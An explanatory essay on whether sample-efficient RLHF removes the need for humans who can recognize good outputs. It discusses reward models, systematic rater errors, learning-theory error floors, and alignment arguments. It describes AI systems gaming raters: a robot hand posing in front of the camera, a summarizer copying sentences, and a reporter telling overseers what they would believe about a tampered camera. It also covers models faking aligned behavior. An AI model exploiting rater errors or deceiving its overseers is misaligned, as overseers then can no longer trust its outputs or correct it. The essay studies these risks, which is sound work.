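# Does sample-efficient learning remove the need for humans to recognize good outputs?

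## What human judgments do in training, and what it means to need fewer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in two stages, and human judgments of its output matter mainly in the second. In the first stage, pretraining, the program predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, using the tokens before it. After each round of predictions, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the program's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. This process doesn't require anyone to grade the output. The resulting model can continue a question about chest pain like a cardiology textbook or like a confused forum post, because its training text contained both.

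Developers then use human judgments to get the kind of answer they want. A label is any human judgment used in training, whether a correct answer, a rating, or a choice between two outputs. Labels cost money, and experts' labels are expensive, so researchers have worked for years to get the same behavior with fewer. They have had considerable success, raising hopes that people may soon have little left to do in training. Whether those hopes are justified depends on what the labels contribute to training.

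### Where the judgments enter

If a company wants a pretrained model to answer patients' questions, the easiest method is to put examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. A developer places a few questions with good answers ahead of the patient's question, and the model continues the pattern. This doesn't change the model's parameters.

In fine-tuning, doctors write or approve answers to hundreds or thousands of questions, and the developer trains the model further on those answers. This changes the model's parameters, so the examples no longer have to be in the prompt.

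Both methods need someone who can supply a good answer. Often people can only pick one out when they see it, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method for tasks of that sort. A rater compares two outputs, A and B, and chooses one. A second model, the reward model, gives each output a score, r(A) and r(B), and converts the scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose A:

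P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point gap gives the higher-scored output about 73%, and a two-point gap gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. It predicts which output a rater will choose, which matches quality only to the extent that raters choose by quality.

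The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process, including the comparisons and the reward model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023, it had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

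The score is a stand-in for what people want, and training against it for too long produces over-optimization: the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first applications of RLHF to a pretrained language model, held this in check with a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, their model trained on

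R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where ρ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, π the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it, and β the strength of the penalty. The further the new model drifts from the old, the more it pays.

A reward model also lets a small set of human labels guide training on many more outputs. For one task, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning on two million outputs, or 400 for every comparison. The raters' good judgments and mistakes both affect how those outputs are scored.

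### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how few labels a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes the practical aim similarly, as fewer queries to human labelers with no loss in the quality of the reward model. The level of performance is essential to the definition because the saving in labels can differ greatly between levels, even within one study. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between a baseline and the best achievable result that a method closes. Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's feedback closed the whole gap with a third of the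 expert's gradings. Putting the feedback into the reward model's prompt took only a fiftieth of the gradings but closed about 35% of the gap.

In the best-known early example, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips using about 900 human judgments. Hopper began by moving at random. A person watched two clips of its motion, each a second or two long, and chose the one closer to a backflip. The program fitted a reward model to the choices so far, trained Hopper against it, and showed the person new pairs of clips, favoring pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed. After those choices, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that Hopper also had about 70 hours of simulated practice.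 The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Six years later, *Preference Transformer* (2023) reported that the same robot learned double backflips, a harder trick, from 300 queries, about a third as many.

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), Krause and Chang of Google trained language models to spot advertisements that break the company's rules. Their baseline used about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. In their own method, a model first sorted the advertisements, and experts then labeled only near-identical pairs that the model had sorted differently. With 250 to 450 expert labels, the larger of their two models agreed with experts more than the baseline did. It scored .56 against .36 on an easier task and .38 against .23 on a harder one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.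 The smaller model did about as well as the baseline.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind team (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the results of 200,000 preference comparisons with fewer than 20,000. They also expect a million comparisons to match the results of a billion, but they extrapolated that thousandfold gain from their curves rather than measuring it, as they did the tenfold gain.

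These numbers don't form a single trend, because the models started with different amounts of knowledge. Hopper started from nothing, so 900 choices had to convey the entire idea of a backflip. A pretrained model already knows a great deal, so labels may serve mostly for elicitation, which means getting the model to use knowledge or skill it already has. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, uses this idea to explain how a strong model can become more accurate than the weaker model that labeled its training data. People disagree about how much labels define what a pretrained model learns and how much they only bring out what it already knows.

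### Number, correctness and recognition

Sample efficiency concerns how many judgments people have to give. Training also requires correctness, meaning that those judgments are right often enough, and recognition, meaning that somebody can tell a good output from a bad one at all.

The term "scalable oversight", meaning the supervision of AI systems with limited human resources, has been used for more than one of these problems, which makes them easy to confuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, focuses on the number of judgments, since designers have a limited oversight budget and should look for efficient ways to use it. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) likewise defines the goal as cutting the cost of high-quality supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman, Hyun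 and colleagues, defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, so its main concern is whether people can recognize good outputs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behavior as separate challenges. Ye and Benton explicitly assume that experts can still judge the outputs but that there are too many to judge.

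Training with fewer labels can require each label to be more accurate. In the advertising experiments, the number of labels fell by a factor of at least 200, but the standard of correctness rose. Crowd workers' labels had agreed with the experts' at .59 on the easier task and .41 on the harder, while the experts agreed with one another at .81 and .78. Krause and Chang report that they need label quality above .8 to beat the crowd's labels reliably, although their harder task fell just short of that and still showed a gain. A project with 300 labels can tolerate less carelessness than one with 100,000, especially when the method has selected the cases that are hardest to judge.

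The DeepMind result concerns only the number of judgments needed. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, simulated all the raters' choices. The same reward model then graded the finished models. If it overrates some kind of bad answer, a model that learns to give such answers gets a better grade.

People can misjudge outputs for ordinary reasons. In another of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and the raters approved because it appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth visible. More labels from the same camera angle would have taught the robot the same trick. Casper and colleagues treat such missing information as a tractable problem, distinct from tasks that people judge badly even with full information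 and plenty of time. Their evidence for the second kind of problem includes a study in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. But almost anyone can recognize a backflip on sight, and the researchers gave the feedback in the backflip experiment themselves, so its 900 labels are poor evidence about tasks where people are unsure what they are looking at.

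### Three ways for a label to go wrong

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can have very different effects, so correctness needs to be divided further. For example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question might prefer the longer, more confident one, which is usually but not always correct.

Some of the rater's wrong labels may be slips, such as misreading a word or clicking the wrong button. These random errors are equally likely on any case and tend to average out. If five raters each slip on 20% of comparisons, independently, their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responded at random.

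Suppose instead that all five raters learned the same outdated dosage rule, which gives the wrong answer in 20% of the comparisons. The majority vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and adding a thousand raters with the same training would not improve it. This is called systematic error, and the wrong labels follow a pattern that a model can learn as a rule. Casper and colleagues describe a real case in which raters asked to select text that met certain constraints came to prefer evasive answers.

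The rater who goes by length and confidence is making a shallow judgment, a label based on an easily seen feature that often, but not always, goes with quality. Shallow judgments are hard to catch because most of the resulting labels are correct. If the longer answer is correct in 90 of 100 pairs, a rater who always picks it scores 90% in an audit. Yet "prefer the longer answer" fits all 100 labels, while "prefer the correct answer" fits only 90. The ten mistakes are systematic because they all occur in pairs where the shorter answer is better.

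In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarize articles. It became what they called a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases on one dataset and 84% on another. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick, so the researchers concluded that some raters had probably checked for little besides copying.

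Evidence from medicine is closer to the example, and it is mixed. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 choices between AI answers from more than 700 clinicians, who tended to prefer longer answers. In the 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choice slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are arguably real merits in a medical answer, so this is weaker evidence of shallow judgment than it first appears. Clinicians seldom chose the answer they had rated less accurate (2.1% of cases) or more harmful (4.0%). But in 39% of cases they had not rated the chosen answer more accurate, and the ratings can't reveal errors that a clinician missed in both answers.

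*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians preferred longer answers. The answers they chose had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for those they rejected. Length no longer had a clear effect once the researchers controlled for other features of style and for which model had written the answer. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 members of the public a set of chatbot replies, five of which the researchers had classed as inaccurate. Between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each inaccurate reply as accurate, but a confident tone made little difference. The rater in the example is therefore a simplification, since there is some evidence that length sways clinicians and less evidence that confidence sways raters.

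Suppose a new method brings a model to the same level of performance with a hundredth of the labels. It would still be an open question whether the method would work if the remaining labels were wrong more often, were wrong in a pattern, or came from people who cannot tell the correct medical answer from one that merely looks correct.

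## The argument that a few wrong judgments still set the target

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that all the human labor available would be too little to make AI systems robustly safe. It rejects a common view among people who work on AI safety, that a few thousand human judgments are about enough and sample efficiency is therefore not a concern. A separate argument, about what the judgments teach, would apply even if a few thousand were plenty.

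The argument compares two rules that a model could learn from the same labels. The intended rule is the standard the designers want the model to follow, such as "prefer the medically correct answer". The rater rule is the standard that predicts what the human raters will say, including their mistakes. For the raters who all learned the same outdated dosage rule, the rater rule is "prefer the correct answer, except on dosages, where the old rule applies". The argument has four premises:

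1. Training selects the rule that best fits the labels.
2. Raters make mistakes in patterns.
3. A rule that includes the pattern fits the labels better than the intended rule does.
4. A more sample-efficient learner finds the better-fitting rule from fewer labels.

On this argument, sample efficiency reduces the number of judgments needed to reach a target but doesn't change the target. If raters follow an outdated dosage rule that is wrong in 20% of comparisons, the intended rule conflicts with about 2,000 labels in a set of 10,000 and about 20 in a set of 100. The raters' rule fits every label in both sets. A learner that needs only the smaller set uses 9,900 fewer judgments but still learns the outdated dosages.

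### Errors that a model can predict

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, calls raters' mistakes "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model can easily learn errors that have a short description. The best explanation of what raters say will include their errors, so it will correctly predict high scores for outputs that lead people to misjudge them. A system that learned this explanation perfectly and pursued high scores would seek out such outputs. Yudkowsky expects this to be fatal if the system is powerful enough. He regards it as a fact about people and their environment that the best explanation includes raters' errors, so a better learning algorithm wouldn't change it.

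Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects a model's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions. But a model with the wrong goal may behave well on every training case, in which case training does not correct the goal.

His earlier Arbital encyclopedia article, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, gives a small example. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the AI to learn "strawberry", but the labels record button presses. Her eyesight, her judgment and the movement of her hand can each affect the label. If she slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the object is a scarf, "whatever gets the button pressed" fits all the labels, including that one, while "strawberry" does not.

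Asking her more questions doesn't necessarily help. If the AI makes a convincing plastic strawberry to find out whether it counts, she presses the button, and her answer supports the wrong concept. Methods that save labels by choosing the most informative cases can fail in the same way whenever the person labeling them can be fooled.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem might appear only in very capable systems, because an AI has to understand the rater fairly well before it can learn her errors. He also thinks machine learning researchers might find a way around it, for example by keeping everything the AI learns about the rater out of its concept of a strawberry.

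In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic rather than just a little wasteful. The other replies that being slightly off everywhere would be fine, and that the danger comes from situations in which ratings are very far from what people want, because a system that strongly optimizes for ratings will look for those situations. The same participant concedes that Yudkowsky's point is compatible with a model that learns from examples of happy and unhappy people and works as hoped. The point describes what happens if a system pursues ratings, but not whether training produces such a system.

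### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Yudkowsky's argument relies on raters making mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center, show that the problem can arise even when every label is correct. (This is the same Christiano who led the backflip experiment.)

They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses camera footage and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI chooses plans whose footage they like. Some plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while a tampered camera still shows it in place.

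To predict the tampered footage, the predictor must represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on easy scenes, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can be sure what happened. Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. The human simulator gives the answer that a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan.

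| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the tampering is undetectable | No | Yes | Yes |

The designers train only on scenes like the first two, where both reporters are always right, so the labels give no reason to prefer one to the other. Adding scenes like the third would make things worse, because the person's label there is wrong and matches the human simulator's answer.

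A mistake on an easy scene has the same effect, since the human simulator can copy it and the direct translator can't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu conclude that the designers need, in some sense, zero systematic error. But if training has some built-in tendency toward the direct translator, they say, it could withstand a small number of errors. They also point out that efficient learning helps. If the reporter needs only 10,000 labels, the designers can accept any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas a billion labels would require a rate near one in a billion.

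If labelers make one independent mistake per thousand labels, a set of 10,000 will contain about ten mistakes, but a set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The four-premise argument leaves out this advantage of needing fewer labels. However, the advantage depends on mistakes being rare. If a rater's shortcut fails in 10% of cases, 300 labels will contain about 30 mistakes.

The three researchers are fairly optimistic about handling wrong labels. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and training a second AI to point out how the person might be mistaken. They are more worried that training might favor the human simulator even when the labels are perfect. They show how this could happen using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, the AI tracks every cell, while people see only the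 number of living cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. A direct translator must store the exact cell pattern of every object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler program, and training that favors simple programs will produce it. The example proves only that this is possible. A language model trained on human writing may already represent the world in terms close to ours, which would make translation easier.

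### The reply that labels only point

The opposing case starts from what a pretrained model has already learned. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, observes that neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal representation of "tree", such as the activity of a single neuron. He argues that this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps only the information about an object that matters at a distance. The exact position of every molecule in an oak makes no difference to someone across the field, so a model with limited capacity does better to represent the oak as a tree. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values just as simply.

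If models already have a concept of human values, labels don't have to define good behavior. They only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the designers mean. As a rough illustration, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one concept from a thousand. Some of those answers can be wrong, provided that no other concept the model has fits them much better. The model would use its concept of human values because it already had that concept and the concept predicted the labels well, and it would treat the raters' mistakes as noise.

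*How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (Hilton, 2022) considers the same possibility in terms of how much human data is needed. The instruction "be intent aligned", meaning roughly "try to do what we want", contains very little information once a model is capable enough to understand exactly what its developers mean by it. In the extreme case, a model could learn everything about how people evaluate outputs without any labels, and a tiny amount of human data would then be enough to make the results of that evaluation its objective. Hilton adds that larger pretrained models need fewer examples, that data quality may matter only in the last few rounds of training, and that models might do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people.

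The behavior of recent models gives this reply some support. The systems that agarriga describes in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* are "really nice and somewhat naive", whereas in the classic story, training against a stand-in for what people want leads AI systems to value things that people don't. This is good evidence that labels can bring out decent behavior, but weaker evidence about which rule the models learned, because people can judge most everyday answers well enough that the intended rule and the rater rule lead to the same answer.

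### Pointing at the wrong concept

Wentworth gives much lower odds than the reply might suggest. Even if a model has a simple concept of human values, he gives only a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback will lead the model to use it, which makes the whole approach about 10% likely to succeed. He worries that the data also fit a concept of the process that produced them, which the model could use instead. The model will avoid that concept only if the labels are good enough to indicate human values but too poor for it to work out how people produced them, and he warns that this window "may not even exist".

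The effect of greater sample efficiency on how long the model stays inside the window depends on how the learner achieves it. Using fewer labels may keep the model inside, because a small set reveals little about the habits of the people who gave them. But a learner that extracts more information from each label will leave the window sooner.

*Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* applies the same worry to a handful of examples. It considers an AI that first builds a detailed model of the world and then sees a few cases of people's values being satisfied. Many concepts would fit those cases, but the true reason they are in the set is that humans picked them, and the designers would have to hope that the AI isn't clever enough to notice this.

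The 2023 dialogue distinguishes having a concept from pursuing it, a difference the reply can obscure. The participant who answers the questions expects an AI to learn something close to the human concept of happiness, even without labels, but doesn't expect training on ratings to make happiness its goal. Whenever ratings and happiness diverge during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward.

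The questioner has a good response, which is that the order of learning matters. Early in training, the AI has no detailed model of how raters work, so simple lessons such as "don't hurt people" could shape its motives first. It's less clear that those lessons would last. The questioner notices that this hope requires the AI to generalize from particular injuries to a general respect for people's bodies, but not so far that it learns a model of the raters.

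A commenter on Hilton's post argues that by the time an AI is advanced enough to understand "be intent aligned", it may already have some other goal, and could use its understanding to fake the behavior its trainers are looking for.

### Whether alignment is a data-quality problem

Hilton lists several reasons why models might need more human data, even though the instruction contains little information. Reinforcement learning can take tens or hundreds of millions of samples to learn a simple video game from scratch, because each reward carries so little information. Studies of models trained from scratch imply a limit on sample efficiency however large the model becomes, although those results don't carry over directly to pretrained models. A model that has learned exactly how its evaluation works may exploit it. As models take on harder and more specialized tasks, developers may also have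 more to tell them about how to behave. Hilton leaves the question open in the post, but in the comments he leans toward thinking that not much data will be necessary in the end.

He wants an answer because ordinary carelessness could be as damaging as tasks that are too hard to judge. Developers can examine every label closely when they have little data, but they have to delegate when they have a lot. One commenter gives the example of Google, which employs thousands of people to rate search results and trains them with a 200-page handbook. A handbook reduces random disagreement among raters, but any error in it reaches all of them.

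Hilton therefore describes outer alignment, the task of giving a model a training signal that rewards what its designers want, as a data-quality problem that is solved if the data correctly favor aligned over unaligned behavior. Another commenter strongly objects that perfect data might produce an aligned system, but so might the right cosmic rays hitting the processor, and nobody calls alignment a cosmic ray problem. The commenter argues that a solution has to use data people can obtain, and that its designers have to plan how the model will generalize while choosing the data. Hilton replies that for a general method such as reinforcement learning, outer alignment is a data-quality problem by definition, and that even a scheme that is perfect on paper would fail if people carried it out badly.

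Much of this dispute is about whether to treat the learning method as fixed. If it is, better labels are the obvious thing to work on, and Hilton's description is useful. The critic wants to choose the method and the data together so that the model generalizes well from labels of ordinary quality. A third commenter explains that labels alone aren't enough, because many different behaviors can fit the same data equally well and only some of them are good.

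### How well each premise holds

Training adjusts a model to reduce its disagreement with the labels, so the claim that it selects the best-fitting rule is nearly true by construction. But training usually stops before the fit is perfect, and developers often penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. When several rules fit about equally well, which one the model learns depends on its prior, meaning the tendencies it has before training on the labels, which come mostly from pretraining. How far a training run overrides the prior has to be determined by experiment.

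Whether raters err in patterns is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task. Raters clearly erred this way when they rewarded copied sentences or approved of a robot hand in front of a camera. People also do it when they judge their own experiences. One participant in the 2023 dialogue estimates that waiting in line takes up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory. Such errors are much less likely when raters judge a backflip.

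If the labels include some of the raters' patterned mistakes, the rater rule must fit them better than the intended rule does. A small set of labels may include none of these mistakes. If a rater's shortcut fails in 10% of cases, ten randomly chosen labels have a 35% chance of containing no failures, and then both rules fit perfectly. Labels can still rule out cruder rules. For example, if a rater sometimes chooses a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one, those choices are evidence against "prefer the longer answer". But apart from random slips, no label can favor the intended rule over the exact rater rule, because the two differ only where the rater is wrong. Better-informed raters help by bringing the rater rule closer to the intended one.

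The weakest premise is the empirical claim that a more efficient learner finds the better-fitting rule sooner. It is plausible when the learner gets more information out of each label, including information about the rater's habits. It may be false when the learner is efficient because its prior already favors the intended rule, since such a learner can reach that rule after a few labels and ignore the mistakes. But a prior can also favor the wrong rule. Christiano, Cotra and Xu warn that a method for learning from less data might itself favor the human simulator, for example by letting the reporter reuse what the predictor has learned about people.

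The conclusion that efficiency leaves the target unchanged is therefore too strong, because a prior that reduces the number of labels needed also helps determine what the model learns. If the labels never distinguish between the two rules, the model learns whichever rule its prior favors. If they do, the model learns the intended rule only if the prior favors it strongly enough to outweigh the labels.

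## How a prior and a few labels together pick out one rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how strong a prior has to be to outweigh raters' patterned mistakes. It describes an idealized learner that starts with a probability for every rule and revises those probabilities after each label. For two competing rules, the formula is simplest in terms of odds:

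odds after a label = odds before it × P(label if the intended rule is right) / P(label if the rater rule is right)

A label that is equally probable under both rules does not change the odds between them. With several independent labels, the learner multiplies the odds by one ratio per label, which is the label's probability under one rule divided by its probability under the other.

### A worked example

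In the earlier example, the raters all learned an outdated dosage rule, so the rater rule differs from the intended rule only on dosages. Suppose that pretraining has given the learner prior odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the intended rule. The two rules favor different answers in 5% of comparisons, and in those the raters always follow the rater rule. The learner's model of the labels gives each one a 10% chance of being a random error and doesn't account for a mistake that all the raters share.

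In the other 95% of comparisons, both rules favor the same answer, so the labels don't affect the odds. Where the rules conflict, the label has a 90% chance under the rater rule and a 10% chance under the intended rule, so each such label multiplies the odds for the rater rule by nine. The first cuts the intended rule's lead from 100:1 to about 11:1, the second brings the rules nearly level, and the third puts the rater rule ahead.

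| Labels | Conflicting cases, on average | Odds if the learner assumes 10% random error | Odds if it assumes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 to 1 for the intended rule | 100 to 1 for the intended rule |
| 20 | 1 | 11 to 1 for the intended rule | 43 to 1 for the intended rule |
| 60 | 3 | 7 to 1 for the rater rule | 8 to 1 for the intended rule |
| 120 | 6 | 5,300 to 1 for the rater rule | 1.6 to 1 for the rater rule |

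With systematic error, more labels can make the result worse. A developer with 20 labels might have a model that gives current dosages, collect 40 more labels to be safe, and end up with a model that gives outdated ones. The result depends partly on chance because the number of conflicting cases varies. A set of 20 labels has about an 8% chance of containing three or more. The chance of containing fewer than three, and so avoiding the outdated model, is 42% with 60 labels and about 0.2% with 200.

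Stopping at 20 labels also limits the developer's evidence against cruder rules. Each label that fits the intended rule but not "prefer the longer answer" multiplies the odds against the cruder rule by nine. This is a numerical version of Wentworth's window between too little information and too much, and there is no guarantee that any number of labels falls within it.

If the prior favors the rater rule, the labels don't correct it. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 for the rater rule. The rules agree on 95% of the labels, and those labels don't change the odds. The first case on which the rules conflict raises the odds to 90 to 1.

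The last column of the table shows that the number of conflicting cases needed to overturn the prior depends on the rate of human error the learner assumes, even when the raters and their labels stay the same. If the learner assumes that 30% of labels are random slips, each conflicting case multiplies the odds for the rater rule by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It then takes six such cases to overturn the same prior instead of three. At an assumed error of 1%, it takes two.

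Assuming a higher rate of random error only delays the outcome and makes the correct labels weaker evidence. At an assumed rate of 50%, the learner would ignore the labels. The underlying problem is the learner's assumption that errors are independent. To keep the intended rule, it has to treat three outdated dosage labels as three independent errors, which at 10% each has a probability of one in a thousand. A shared mistake would easily explain all three, but the learner's hypotheses don't include one.

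### Random errors and adversarial errors

Learning theorists worked out in the 1980s how much harm wrong labels do when the errors are random. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to spot smugglers from past searches, some of which gave the wrong result. The official has N candidate rules, one of which is right. Each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half, regardless of the case or the other labels. The official picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

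On average, the right rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a share d of the cases disagrees with η + d(1 − 2η) of them, which is always more. To rule out every candidate with an error above ε, the official has to detect a gap of at least ε(1 − 2η). The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square, so the official will succeed with probability at least 1 − δ after

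m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

labels. Random error therefore raises the number of labels by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². The factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, about 6 at 30% and 100 at 45%, but it's finite for any rate below one half. The official doesn't even need to know the error rate in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules provides an estimate. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite sets of rules. It proves that the number of labels needed still grows with one over the square of the distance between η and one half, up to logarithmic factors.

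The result depends on the error rate being the same for every case. Angluin and Laird give an example in which the right answer is always "yes". Labelers are wrong on 60% of one type of case, which makes up a tenth of all cases, and on 48% of the rest. The right rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that gives "no" for the rarer type and "yes" for the rest disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner with enough labels will therefore choose the wrong rule, even though most labels are correct.

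Labelers need to be usually right on each type of case that the learner can tell apart, not just overall. If only 40% of the medical raters had learned the old dosages, about three in five of the conflicting labels would favor the intended rule, and collecting more labels would help. In reinforcement learning, too, the error rate on each question can matter more than the average.

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replace chance with an adversary. Each example has a probability η of coming from an opponent who knows the right rule and the learner's program, and who can choose both the case and its label. They prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless η is smaller than ε/(1 + ε). In other words, a rate η of malicious errors sets a floor of

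ε = η / (1 − η)

on the error that a learner can guarantee. If 10% of the examples are malicious, the floor is about 11%, and no amount of data or computing power lowers it.

A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose two rules disagree on only one kind of case, which makes up a share ε of all cases. Honest examples of that case arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε, and the opponent sends the same case with the opposite label at a rate of η. If the two rates are equal, the learner receives as many yes labels as no labels on that case, whichever rule is right, so it has no basis for choosing between the rules. The wrong choice gives it an error of ε.

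A learner that guesses at random on the contested cases halves its expected error. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner can reach this halved minimum with a reasonable number of examples. The paper also considers an opponent who sees the data and can flip a share η of the labels but can't change the cases. The lowest error a learner can guarantee is then 2η if it has to commit to one answer for each case, and η if it may randomize. With 10% of labels flipped, those minimums are 20% and 10%.

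These error floors are for the worst opponent and the least favorable mix of cases. Medical raters aren't trying to fool anyone, but their shared mistake sets a floor for the same reason, since their labels are exactly what they would be if the old dosages were right. A learner that fits those labels perfectly is wrong in 5% of comparisons, however many it sees.

### Learners that model the rater's mistakes

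One remedy is to give the learner hypotheses about both what is good and how raters go wrong. In the dosage example, one hypothesis could be that correct answers are good and raters follow an outdated rule on dosages. This hypothesis predicts every label as well as the rater rule does, so the conflicting cases no longer count against the intended rule. If the learner's prior makes it ten times as probable as the rater rule, it will still be ten times as probable after a million labels.

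*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand that only appeared to be holding an object. If the learner knows that the rater believed the robot had grasped the object, it can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the camera. In the paper's model, a rater's score is the sum of the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she values it. If she believes there was one full grasp and gives a score of 1, the learner infers that she values a grasp at 1. The actual clip contains no grasp, so the learner scores it 0.

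Some ambiguity may remain even if the learner knows exactly what the rater believes. If the rater thinks every successful grasp was also gentle, her scores reveal the combined value of grasping and gentleness but not the value of either one. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Since nobody has an exact model of a rater's beliefs, they propose using a broader model that can represent the true one, perhaps built from a large pretrained model. They leave testing this proposal to future work.

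Experiments, mostly with simulated people, suggest that modeling people's mistakes helps in inferring their goals. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated people biases such as shortsightedness and excessive optimism, then used Bayes' rule to infer these people's goals from their actions. When the biases were modeled as random noise, the inferences could be worse than the prior alone. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

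A bias can even help a learner that understands it. In one of their driving simulations, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her preferences about speed, so her driving revealed almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her behavior gave a learner with the right model about half the information needed to identify which of four sets of preferences she had.

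Knowing where raters are unreliable can also help. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyzes feedback that is systematically biased in a small share of situations. If the learner can reliably identify those situations, it can concentrate its questions there and keep its shortfall within a chosen limit. In the medical example, somebody would have to know that dosages were the problem before the labels could show it.

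### Why behavior can't separate preferences from mistakes

A learner that considers both preferences and mistakes has a new problem, because different combinations of the two can produce the same labels. The outdated dosage labels might come from people who want correct answers but are misinformed, or from people who prefer the old dosages and choose them without error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem arises for any observed behavior.

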